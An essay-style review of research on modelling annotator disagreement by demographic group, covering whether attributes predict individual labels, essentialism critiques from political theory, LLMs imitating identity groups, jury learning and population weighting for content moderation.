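Some results do favour demographic attributes. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding annotators' attributes to the text improved predictions, while adding their ID numbers made predictions worse. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that directs each prediction to specialized sub-networks, based partly on the annotator's demographics. On toxicity, it had a lower average error than every competing system in every demographic group. Only about 40% of the toxicity annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so recognition of familiar people is a less complete explanation for this result than for others.

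The same model did worse than a simpler competitor on chatbot safety, where demographics had little influence on the ratings. It also learned a representation of each annotator, and it differed from the competing systems in both its design and the information it received. Its success on other tasks therefore suggests that attributes can sometimes help, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from them.

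### Where groups do differ

Researchers who compare groups' average labels, instead of predicting individuals' labels, regularly find differences. For *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) recruited 543 people in Britain and the United States to mark which of ten social dimensions, such as support, conflict or romance, they saw in comments from Instagram, Reddit and YouTube. Across 28,775 annotations, men chose an average of 1.83 labels per comment and women 1.70. The mix of labels also differed by gender. The chi-square was 143.33 on 10 degrees of freedom, far larger than chance would produce if the annotations were independent.

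A chi-square grows with the amount of data, though, so it is a poor measure of how large a difference is. For the roughly 50,000 labels these annotators chose, a chi-square of 143.33 corresponds to a Cramér's V of only about 0.05. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe the demographic effects as modest and found that the platform a comment came from mattered more.

They also conclude that people from the same group agree with one another more than annotators in general do, but their figures only partly support this. When annotators judged whether Reddit comments expressed support, their overall agreement was 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was lower among men, at 0.20, and slightly higher among women, at 0.25, which is still very far from a single shared view.

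Larger differences might appear when the content is about the annotators' own group. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) took 25,500 news comments, a third of which mentioned African Americans and a third LGBTQ people. Five American raters from each of three pools judged every comment. The pools were African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither.

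| Judgment | Control pool's odds relative to the LGBTQ pool | Control pool's odds relative to the African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Attack on identity | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

A ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label. Most of these differences are small. If half of the LGBTQ pool's ratings called a set of comments identity attacks, a ratio of 0.905 would mean 47.5% of the control pool's ratings did. The ratios for threats are further from 1, but the pools rarely differed much on whether a particular comment was a threat.

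The pools differed more on some comments than the averages suggest. On about 12% of comments, the mean toxicity rating of either specialized pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. About 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly.

The differences also ran in both directions. One comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and all five LGBTQ raters called it toxic, while none of the control raters did. Four of the five control raters, but none of the LGBTQ raters, called a sarcastic comment about Christians who love their neighbour unless he is gay toxic. Reversals like these largely cancel out when researchers average over thousands of comments.

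Goyal and colleagues selected such examples from the comments with the largest differences, and with five raters per pool, some extreme splits will occur by chance. A second control pool would have shown how often two sets of raters from the same population differ by a full point. Without one, readers cannot treat the 12% as the share of comments on which identity matters, although the concentration of identity mentions suggests that chance does not fully explain the differences.

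In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) found another reason for caution about group differences. If a dataset contains 50 ratings from one unusually strict older woman, treating them as independent evidence about older women will make the whole group look stricter than it is. Maurer and colleagues avoided this by estimating a baseline for each annotator and one for each text.

With personal baselines included, no annotator attribute had a clear effect on its own in either of the two datasets analysed in full, one on offensiveness and one on hate speech. An earlier analysis of the offensiveness data, without these baselines, had reported demographic effects. The new method shrinks small effects towards zero, so it may have missed weak ones.

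The remaining effects came mostly from wording, and some came from particular combinations of annotator and text. The number of hateful words in a comment affected older annotators' offensiveness ratings more than younger annotators'. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while the reverse was true among liberals. In a third dataset, on toxicity, women appeared to rate comments with slurs about prostitution more severely.

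Some of these patterns may not generalize. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the third dataset's 4,309 annotators into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

### The dividing line moves

If group differences depend on the content, the attribute that matters should change from one item to the next. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, examined this with about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults. For each of 112 comparisons, such as Democrats with Republicans or young Democrats with old ones, she trained a classifier to predict from the image alone whether the two groups would rate it similarly or one would rate it substantially higher. She reports accuracy on whichever of these two outcomes is harder to predict, so 50% is roughly chance.

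The classifier's accuracy was 68.7% for party and 78.9% for ideology, but only 50% to 58% for demographic comparisons such as gender, age and education. When Sirotkina extended the model to learn from individual ratings and the raters' attributes, accuracy rose to 68.9% for age, 62.0% for gender and 61.0% for education. Income still had no detectable effect. Republicans and conservatives mostly gave the higher ratings to a picture of soldiers at the border, while Democrats and liberals mostly gave the higher ratings to one of an LGBTQ rally.

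The direction of the gender gap also varied by topic. Women gave the higher average rating to 76% of the images about guns, and men to 78% of those about LGBTQ issues. Someone who pooled the topics might conclude that gender hardly matters.

Sirotkina also checked how reliably the data measured each gap by randomly splitting each group's members in two and calculating every image's gap once with each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.74 for party but only 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. Most of the apparent gender gap for any single image was therefore sampling noise, even though a typical image had about 65 raters. A moderation dataset with three to five annotators per comment could not realistically measure the gender gap for a single comment.

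Her results concern group averages, however. Her classifier can correctly predict that Republicans will like an image more than Democrats do without being able to predict what a particular Republican will think of it.

### Real differences, weak predictions

These findings are compatible, because a difference between group averages can be real and still be a poor predictor of individual answers. Suppose that 40% of group A and 50% of group B would call a certain comment harmful. If researchers asked 500 people from each group, the gap would be about three times its standard error, so they could be confident it was real. But guessing "not harmful" for everyone would be right 55% of the time, and knowing each person's group would not improve that accuracy. Group membership would explain 1% of the variance in answers.

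Now suppose the comment attacks group B, and the rates are 30% and 70%. Guessing a person's label from their group is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing the group, and the groups explain 16% of the variance. If the next comment is a joke that members of group B enjoy and outsiders find offensive, the rates might be reversed. Both groups would then average 50% across the two comments, and a model that learned only each group's general severity would predict no better than one that ignored groups.

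But averaging cannot fully explain the negative results. The group layers in the 2023 experiment worked on the content of each comment, so they could have learned that a group is strict about one kind of comment and lenient about another. Perhaps such differences are too rare in general toxicity data to matter, or are already visible in people's own labels.

The weak predictions do not refute the charge that majority labels erase minority values. Group B objects to the labels on particular comments where it loses the vote, and those may be a small part of a dataset on which the groups otherwise agree. But the findings do affect how a developer should use group data to prevent such losses.

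The evidence is strongest for using demographic categories to recruit annotators. Goyal and colleagues' results support asking LGBTQ people about comments that mention LGBTQ people, and Maurer and colleagues recommend that many women of different backgrounds label texts that contain slurs against women. The women don't need to agree, since each contributes her own judgment.

The choice of raters also affects the model trained on their labels. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on each pool's labels and measured how often it ranked a toxic comment above a non-toxic one. On HateCheck, a test set of hate speech, the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels scored 0.792 and the control model scored 0.746. On a test set of ordinary news comments, the LGBTQ pool's model scored lower than the control model, 0.869 to 0.903. Other people had decided the correct answers in both test sets, so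 these scores cannot establish which pool judged better.

Group data also help identify the items that divide people. Sirotkina's results support forecasting which political images will split Democrats from Republicans, but her reliability check indicates that forecasting splits by gender or age would need far more raters. A platform could use the same approach to select disputed comments for human review. *P1SCO* supports recording and reporting who the annotators were, since a pool with more men would produce a slightly different mix of labels.

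The case for predicting an individual's judgment from attributes is much weaker. If a developer has someone's past labels, the two studies by Orlikowski and colleagues suggest using those and expecting the person's group to add little. In jury learning, the prediction for a seat is therefore better supported when the seat belongs to a real annotator with past labels than when it is only a list of attributes.

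When there are no past labels, demographic attributes are a poor substitute. A developer with no annotators from group B cannot get the missing judgments by telling a model to predict for "group B", and would have to ask some of its members.

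## Whether modelling groups essentializes them

Recruiting people because they belong to group B raises the first objection to perspectivism, that it is essentialist. Demographic attributes only weakly predict an individual's labels, but this does not answer the objection, because a category can predict poorly and still determine how a developer treats the people in it.

### Four practices with one name

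The political theorist Anne Phillips (2010), in *What’s wrong with essentialism?*, distinguishes four practices that critics call essentialist:

1. Attributing a characteristic to everyone in a category, as in "women are caring".
2. Attributing it to the category itself, so that a woman is caring because she is a woman, not because her society expects it of her.
3. Treating a collective such as "women" or "the working class" as a single political actor.
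4. Policing the category, by telling people who lack the expected trait that they do not really belong.

Phillips finds policing the most clearly wrong. Attributing traits to everyone in a category is partly a matter of degree, because nobody can analyse a society without generalizing. She cites a review of 124 meta-analyses that found small or close-to-zero differences between men and women in 78% of cases. A generalization about women can have some basis and still be a large exaggeration.

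In annotation, the charge contains four claims, each true of some designs and false of others.

| Claim | A design that does this | A design that does not |
|---|---|---|
| It treats a group as uniform | One predicted label for the whole group | A prediction for each annotator, or the share of each answer within the group |
| It treats the group's outlook as fixed | One adjustment per group for all topics and years | Effects that vary with the text, and regular relabelling |
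| It lets a few members speak for all | Three members' labels used as the group's view | The same labels used as three people's views |
| It reduces a person to one category | A model with a layer for gender alone | An annotator ID, or several attributes combined |

Soft labels and multi-annotator models without attributes do not use groups, so they cannot treat a group as uniform. They can still treat people's outlooks as fixed. An annotator model trained on this year's labels will keep predicting the same judgments after the annotators have changed their minds, and the only remedy is to collect new labels from them.

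A group's outlook can also vary by topic, as the gender gap did in Sirotkina's image ratings, and a single adjustment for gender would miss this. None of these models explains why groups differ, so using one does not commit a developer to Phillips's second practice. Cercas Curry and colleagues attribute agreement within demographic groups to shared experience, which is a social explanation.

The problem of a few members speaking for all comes from small samples. Suppose 70% of group B would call our comment harmful. Three members drawn at random would all call it harmful 34% of the time (0.7³), and the developer might conclude that the group is unanimous. With ten members, the chance that all of them call it harmful falls to 3%.

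Policing can happen when developers clean their data. If a developer judges annotators' reliability by how often they agree with their own group, the one member of group A who objected to the comment, already outvoted by her group, will also look unreliable, and her label will count for less.

### Shared perspective, different opinions

In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the philosopher Iris Marion Young explains how groups can matter politically without having an essence. She was answering critics who held that movements organized around race, gender or sexuality split citizens into selfish factions. She thought part of their mistake was assuming that a group consists of people who share some essential attribute. Any such attribute excludes some people who identify with the group. Many members don't consider their membership important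 to who they are, and members usually disagree about politics.

Young defines groups by relations instead. Social structures put people in positions with different power and resources, and those positions affect what people experience and know about their society but don't determine what they conclude. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, credits Young with the idea that people can hold diverse opinions within a single perspective.

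For example, two members of group B might both recognize a word in the comment as a slur that people have used against them. One calls the comment harmful. The other calls the comment harmless, thinking the writer is mocking people who use the slur. Their opinions differ, but they share a perspective, and both know something group A may have missed.

On this account, a developer can have good reason to recruit members of group B without expecting them to agree. Fleisig and colleagues make a similar argument when they propose treating lived experience as a form of expertise. But a label records only an annotator's conclusion. The two annotators' labels would contradict each other, and the data would not show that both had recognized the slur. Perspectivist datasets therefore mostly record opinion, in Young's terms. Written explanations, like those in the smaller LeWiDi datasets, preserve more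 of the perspective.

Young also distinguishes groups from aggregates, which outsiders create by sorting people according to some attribute, as an insurance company does with smokers. A demographic column in a dataset sorts people in much the same way. Some of its categories may correspond to social positions that affect how people read a comment, while others, such as "aged 25–34", may be little more than survey categories.

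Phillips summarizes Young's earlier idea that women form a "series" because the same social structures affect them all, but become a group in the full sense only when they unite for a common purpose. Annotators who work alone and never meet have not united in this way. Their average label is a statistic about them, and a developer who presents it as the position of women treats the collective as a single actor.

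### When a group should represent itself

Mansbridge, a political scientist, asks when disadvantaged groups should have their own members as representatives, an arrangement political theorists call descriptive representation. She considers essentialism its greatest drawback. Insisting that women represent women implies that all women share some quality, and also that women cannot represent men. She still thinks the benefits outweigh this drawback in four contexts, some of which fit annotation better than others.

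| Context | Benefit in a legislature | Benefit in annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust between groups | Constituents and representatives with shared experience communicate better | Little, since annotators rarely communicate with the people they represent |
| Interests that nobody has yet fully articulated | Members of the group contribute knowledge from experience | Large, since they can recognize new insults or harms that the guidelines omit |
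| A history of doubt about the group's ability to rule | Visible office-holders counter the doubt | None while annotators are anonymous |
| Low legitimacy after past discrimination | Members of the group become more attached to the political system | Possible, if the platform discloses who labelled the data and the labels affect decisions |

Mansbridge's argument relies mainly on deliberation, and annotators who label alone do not deliberate, which weakens the case for descriptive representation in annotation. But the absence of elections strengthens that case. She argues that when representatives simply vote on conflicting interests, an outsider can serve a group well enough, because an outsider who neglects the group may lose the next election. Annotators do not face elections, so those from one group have no comparable incentive to consider another group's interests.

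A developer could avoid choosing groups by drawing annotators at random from the population. Mansbridge rejects this method for legislatures because lawmaking takes skill, but labelling comments usually takes much less. However, random panels would often leave out small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have no member on 82% of panels of ten.

Mansbridge suggests three questions for deciding which groups need deliberate recruitment. What has reduced the group's share of seats below its share of the population? Do its members think they are able to represent themselves? Have dominant groups ever deliberately made it hard or illegal for them to do so? The answers can differ between a legislature and a dataset. Women hold a minority of the world's elected offices but were the larger group among the DICES annotators, so they would not need extra places in that dataset.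 Developers would have to check each annotator pool separately.

Mansbridge's questions make recruiting by group less essentialist because the justification is a history of exclusion, not a shared nature, and it no longer holds once the barriers disappear. Mansbridge (2023) later adds in *Contingent Yes Revisited* that the effort spent on descriptive representation should vary with need. For annotation, this would mean recruiting members of a group to label comments about that group, but perhaps not recruiting by group for a logical inference task.

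She also recommends several representatives from each group, mainly because members of a group disagree with each other. Her example is two Black members of Congress. One declined to support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, and the other condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. She argues that having both in Congress represented Black Americans better than having either one alone. By the same reasoning, a developer recruiting from group B should look for people who differ in ways such as age, class or politics.

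### Language models as members of a group

The charge of essentialism is strongest against developers who ask a language model to answer as a member of a group. The developer names the group, the model generates an opinion, and no member of the group takes part.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this practice with 3,200 participants in the United States and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. They chose 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. For each identity and question, they collected 100 open-ended answers from people with that identity, 100 from outsiders imitating them, and 100 from each model, prompted to answer from that identity's perspective.

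They first checked for misportrayal, which means that a model's answers resemble the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. For a question about what it is like to have the identity in American society today, they tested four models on six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

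Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models were closer to the imitations in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The six measures reuse the same answers, so the comparisons are not independent, but they do show that the finding does not depend on one way of measuring similarity.

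Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 once mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues trace such answers to the training data. Online text seldom identifies its author's demographics, and when it explicitly mentions a group, an outsider may well have written it.

They also found flattening, meaning that a model's answers vary less than those of real group members. This happened for nearly every identity, model and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five options, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. They attribute this to training, which rewards a model for producing the most likely text. Asked about being non-binary, for instance, models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns, whereas one participant said they used both "he" and "they".

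Two changes partly helped. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of Black men, though not with every model. Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, made its answers more varied, but they became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's. Developers who only want varied answers may not need demographic categories. Random invented personas, described by things like pets and favourite meals, produced the widest range in three of the four models.

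The results for annotation are milder. Wang and colleagues found that identity made little difference to the answers when people and models judged whether messages were toxic or rewrote text more positively, so they found no misportrayal in these tasks. They accept that models could replace annotators in some cases, such as datasets that would be too expensive to label by hand. However, the toxicity test used only three messages and compared only racial groups, so it does not show how well models would reproduce non-binary people's judgments of toxicity. The models also flattened groups in the annotation tasks, which would remove the dissent within groups that perspectivists want to keep.

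All four models are now several generations old. Wang and colleagues expect the same problems in newer models trained the same way, but make no claim about other methods, such as training on texts linked to their writers' demographics.

### Several opinions for each group

If flattening is the problem, a developer could ask for several opinions from each group. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, do this to predict how a country's population would answer a survey question:

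1. A language model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity is relevant to the question. Age and gender always count.
2. The method combines these attributes into groups and estimates each group's size by multiplying the attributes' shares of the population. A language model then removes combinations that it classes as implausible.
3. A model writes a fictional persona for each group, followed by several different opinions about the question, almost three on average.
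4. A model predicts a distribution of answers from each opinion. The method averages these within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues compared the predictions with real survey results for 28,763 question–country pairs. They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance from the real results, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

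| Model | Full method | Several opinions, no groups | One opinion per group | Country name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.287 | 0.302 | 0.306 | 0.322 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.268 | 0.306 | 0.385 | 0.391 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.276 | 0.315 | 0.396 | 0.408 |

With every model, giving each group a single opinion was less accurate than using no groups. With the two Qwen models, it was barely more accurate than naming only the country. Groups improved the predictions when each had several opinions. Treating groups as uniform was therefore a practical mistake in this test as well as a theoretical one, but using groups was not.

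A smaller set of health and environmental questions gave a similar result for three of the models. Mistral-7B instead did best with one opinion per group (0.275, compared with 0.328 for the full method).

A national prediction can be accurate even when predictions for particular groups are wrong, if the errors cancel out. Wu and colleagues checked for this using individual survey responses, which were available for 79% of the groups. With Qwen2.5-7B, using several opinions instead of one reduced the average distance for a group from 0.381 to 0.267. The method therefore captured some real variation within groups.

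However, the model invents the opinions, and the method gives each one equal weight within its group. If the model writes one opinion in favour and one against, the group will appear about evenly divided even if 90% of its members take the same side. The personas can also be stereotypes. In an example about Pakistan, Muhammad, Aisha, Abdul Rauf and Umm Zainab hold different views on the environment, but the model describes each as either devout or active at a mosque.

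The plausibility filter raises a more serious problem. It removed nearly half of the combinations whose estimated share of the population was above zero. In the published example for Belgium, the only Muslims left are of working age and have no tertiary education. By the method's own estimates, working-age Muslim men with tertiary education are about 1% of the population, yet the final list includes another group with a share below 0.02%. This resembles the policing Phillips describes, since the filter removed Muslims who did not fit the model's associations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can exclude real minority combinations, and they advise against using their method in place of surveys or consultation.

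### Three ways to reduce the problem

Developers who work with real annotators have better options, the most direct of which is to model individuals. Lowmanstone and colleagues chose algorithms that learn from annotators' past labels because of concerns about predicting behaviour from demographics. Jury learning can likewise use particular annotators as jurors. This avoids treating a group as uniform or a person as one category. But it works only if the dataset identifies its annotators, and *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) notes that few datasets do.

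A developer who reports results by group can show the spread within each one. For our comment, the report would give one objection out of seven in group A and three out of three in group B, instead of "A finds it harmless, B finds it harmful". It could also include the uncertainty that comes from asking only three people. If those three were a random sample of group B, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole group that objects would run from 29% to 100%.

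The third option is to combine attributes, as Zhang and Çöltekin do in their model. Sirotkina compares groups such as Democratic women and Republican men, and criticizes perspectivist datasets for mostly recording attributes in isolation. Developers can also ask annotators about more than demographics. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* adds annotators' values and beliefs, and Fleisig and colleagues report that people's social media use and opinions about online toxicity greatly help predict hate speech labels.

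Combining attributes makes each group smaller, so a few members are more likely to speak for all. Two genders, five age bands, five racial groups and four levels of education make 200 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 annotators would have an average of five people in each and probably none in some. Adding attributes can also make predictions worse. When Wu and colleagues used all five attributes for every health and environmental question, instead of selecting the relevant ones, the distance between Qwen3-14B's predictions and the real results rose from 0.239 to 0.350.

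### Why auditors need the categories

A developer who recorded no demographic categories would avoid the charge of essentializing groups, but nobody could then discover that the decision on our comment had gone against every member of group B. The finding that majority labels matched White annotators' judgments better than Black annotators' also depended on a record of race. Lowmanstone and colleagues' regression shows that models predict dissenters less accurately, but because it uses no demographic data, it cannot show whether those dissenters come disproportionately from one group.

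Phillips warns against denying differences as well as exaggerating them. If people assume everyone is the same, they may see no harm in expecting minorities to follow the dominant group's practices. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes*, an introduction to later essays on Mansbridge's argument, describes a similar dilemma for scholars of representation, who have to weigh the risk of essentializing women against the risk of reinforcing male dominance.

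An audit needs categories only to compare the average override rates of different groups. An annotator's override rate is the share of that person's labels that differ from the system's final decisions. If the platform leaves our comment up, it overrides one of the seven labels from group A and all three from group B. One comment proves little, but a gap that persists over thousands of comments would be evidence that the system regularly decides against one group. The comparison does not assume that the group's members agree, or that their differences from other people are natural or permanent.

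Auditors should also check combinations of attributes. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of annotators in four groups, with these override rates:

| | White | Black | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Women | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The system overrides Black women three times as often as it does White women or Black men, but an audit by gender alone or race alone would show no difference.

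Auditing does not require the model to use demographic categories. A developer can train an annotator model on past labels alone, store the demographic data separately, and give that data only to auditors. The model would then not base its predictions on group membership, but auditors could still detect unequal treatment.

Fleisig and colleagues warn that repeatedly asking minorities for their opinions can burden them without improving the service they receive, and that detailed records threaten their privacy. The smallest groups face the greatest privacy risk, because a few attributes may be enough to identify a member. These groups' override rates are also the hardest to estimate reliably.

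## Who chooses the groups and how much each counts

Before a developer can recruit members of group B or audit their override rate, somebody has to decide that group B is worth recording. Annotators rarely make that decision. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators supply the labels, but people with authority over them, such as a project manager or a client, often choose which values take priority. They add that developers have no formula for deciding which of the people affected by a system should come first.

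The second objection to perspectivism is that someone has to choose the groups and how much each counts. How serious this is depends on whether those choices can also decide the verdict. Jury learning is the clearest case because the developer must write these choices down.

### How jury learning works

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built their system on a dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated the toxicity of each comment on a scale from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had also reported their gender, race, education, politics and age, whether they were parents, and whether religion was important to them. The system works as follows:

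1. A model learns to predict each annotator's ratings. It combines an embedding of the comment with one for the annotator and one for each of the annotator's groups. The group embeddings let it borrow information from similar people when an annotator has rated few comments, and the annotator embedding captures how that person differs from them.
2. The practitioner, meaning whoever sets up the classifier, fills in the jury composition, which normally has 12 seats. A seat can require one characteristic, such as being Black, or several, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman. It can also name a particular annotator.
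3. When a new comment arrives, the model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would judge it.
4. The system draws many juries at random that fit the composition (100 in the evaluation), filling the seats with real annotators. If the question is yes or no, each jury decides by majority vote. If the answer is a rating, the system takes the jury's mean.
5. The system ranks the juries by their results, and the middle one gives the verdict. It also reports how much the juries differed, for example that 85% of them found the comment toxic.

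Taking the median protects the verdict against an unusual draw of jurors or bad predictions for a few of them, but not against a model that misjudges most members of a group in the same way. Each classification jury decides by majority vote, so an outvoted juror has no more effect on that jury's verdict than an outvoted annotator has on a majority label, although with a jury the practitioner has chosen who can form the majority.

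The model predicts individuals' ratings fairly well. For annotators whose past ratings it had learned from, its predictions on new comments were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version that knew the annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from people's own past ratings, as the experiments with annotator ID numbers would suggest. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators (off by 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). Jury learning's errors for the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.62.

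### The juries that moderators chose

To see how people would fill the jury seats, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 content moderators, most of whom worked on the chat platform Discord. Each moderator read a sample of comments from an imaginary platform and filled 12 seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers could analyse only 16 of the juries because the other two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

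For comparison, the researchers calculated the original dataset's "implicit jury", the average make-up of the people who labelled each comment. It was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, or about nine of the 12 seats, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members.

Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, but what counted as "equal" depended partly on the categories on the form. It listed seven racial categories, so a moderator who treated them all alike would give White people one or two seats. If the form had listed only "White" and "non-White", the same principle would have given White people six.

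Gordon and colleagues then ran the juries on test comments and compared the verdicts with those of the standard classifier. For this test they scored each jury by its jurors' mean rating, instead of counting votes, and called a comment toxic if the median jury's score was at least 1, or "slightly toxic". On average, 13.6% of the decisions changed. Verdicts changed more often on contested comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed, and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

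The model also predicted the ratings of jurors in these more diverse juries much better than the standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05. This is good evidence that jury learning can represent people whom the usual method represents badly.

The 13.6% is harder to interpret because two things changed at once. The juries had a different makeup from the original annotator pool, and the jury model predicts ratings differently from the standard classifier. Even a jury with the dataset's own proportions would probably have reversed some decisions. Using the same jury model to compare the moderators' juries with one that matches the dataset would show how much of the change came from the choice of groups.

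Seven moderators said they gave groups more or less voice according to their relevant experience, and six according to past marginalization. Three considered whether a group was likely to rate as toxic the content that other groups find toxic, which means they chose jurors partly by how they expected them to vote.

### How the seats decide the comment

The running example shows how much the result depends on the mix of groups. Suppose the dataset contains many people from groups A and B, who object to our comment at the same rates as the ten annotators, with one in seven objecting in group A and everyone in group B. The practitioner has 12 seats to fill.

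| Seats for A | Seats for B | Average share voting "harmful" | Juries with a majority for "harmful" | Tied juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 36% | 3% | 10% |
| 7 | 5 | 50% | 26% | 40% |
| 6 | 6 | 57% | 60% | 40% |

With nine seats for group A, the median jury finds the comment harmless. With six, it finds the comment harmful, although nobody has changed their mind. With seven seats for group A and five for the others, the average vote and the median jury are both tied, so the practitioner also needs a rule for ties.

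The ten original annotators could instead be divided by age into five younger and five older people, with two in each group objecting. Because both groups object at a rate of 40%, giving each group six seats produces 40% for "harmful", as does any other division of the seats, and the comment stays up. Members of group B still sit on these juries, but they hold about 30% of the seats, matching their share of the original pool.

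Giving every group an equal number of seats therefore removes the comment if the groups are A and B, but leaves it up if they are young and old. The practitioner has to choose an attribute before applying the principle, so it is less neutral than it sounds.

Real data can have the same pattern. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* analyses sexism labels in which ethnicity made a significant difference but age did not, so reserving seats by age would probably change few verdicts. Compared with White annotators, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of labelling a tweet sexist, and Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds. If a White annotator has a 40% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have a 79% chance and a Latino annotator 23%. A developer who combined Black and Latino annotators in equal numbers as one "minority"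 category would get an average of 51%, which is far from either group's figure.

Practitioners can also vary the jury's composition with the comment. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, six seats are permanent and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo", or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". This fits the evidence that people divide along different lines on different topics. It also requires the practitioner to decide which topics concern which groups. A comment that insults group B without using a listed hashtag would go to the ordinary jury.

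### Choosing a population to represent

A developer might try to avoid choosing weights by matching the annotators to a real population. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) adapts a method from survey research to do this. It divides annotators into groups and gives each person the weight

w = P / S

where P is the group's share of the target population and S is its share of the annotators. The method then copies labels in proportion to these weights, so that the training data resemble the population.

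In our example, group B supplies 30% of the annotators. If it is 15% of the country, each of its members gets a weight of 0.5 and each member of group A gets 1.21. The weighted share for "harmful" falls from 40% to 27%, so matching the country weakens group B's position. If the comment appeared in a forum where group B is 60% of the users, weighting to match the forum would raise the share to 66%. Each figure accurately represents a population, but the developer has to decide which population should judge the comment. The method also needs population figures for every attribute it uses, which favours attributes that official statistics or surveys already cover.

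Wu and colleagues evaluate their method with three sets of weights instead of committing to one. The first weights each group by its population, the second weights all groups equally, and the third uses inverse weights, which count smaller groups more. If the ten annotators mirror the population, and inverse weights are proportional to one divided by a group's size, the share for "harmful" would be 40%, 57% and 74%, respectively. Reporting all three would at least show readers that the verdict depends on the weighting.

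These calculations work because everyone belongs to either group A or group B. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that developers cannot combine overlapping groups with the same formula. If a developer gives half the weight to group B's average opinion and half to women's, women in group B count in both averages and men in group A count in neither. To count everyone once, the developer would have to use the four combinations of group and gender, some of which may have hardly any annotators.

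### Who is left out before the weighting

Jury learning cannot give a group more seats than it has annotators, because no one can fill two seats on the same jury. The interface blocks groups that are too small and shows a message telling the practitioner to collect more data. With our ten annotators, a practitioner could not reserve six seats for group B, which has three members. In the moderators' study, the researchers had to drop an average of 4% of the requested seats because the dataset had too few people with the specified combination of attributes.

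The restriction is reasonable, since without it a few people would speak for everyone in their group, but it leaves the smallest groups with no reserved seats until somebody pays to recruit more of their members. A group also gets none if the dataset has no column for it. For example, the annotators in Gordon and colleagues' dataset reported whether religion was important to them. If that was the only question about religion, nobody could use the dataset to reserve seats for Muslims or Jews.

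In August 2026, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, described how people disappeared from their own data. They trained language models to express the opinions of 13 American groups, using survey answers from the Pew American Trends Panel. The groups came from five attributes: politics, gender, education, income and marital status. To make each group large enough, the researchers did the following:

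- They counted independents who lean towards a party as members of that party, and dropped people with no leaning.
- They kept only men and women, and dropped everyone else from the gender groups.
- They merged divorced, separated and widowed people into one group.
- They used a question for a group only if more than 30 of its members had answered it.

The training data then listed each group's most common answer as preferred and all the others as rejected. If 40% of a group had chosen one answer, 35% another and 25% a third, the model would learn to prefer the first over the other two. This repeats the problem with majority labels inside every group, and it is worse in one respect because the winning answer needs only a plurality. Zhao and colleagues say that a model built this way reflects a group's most common answer rather than the range of its answers.

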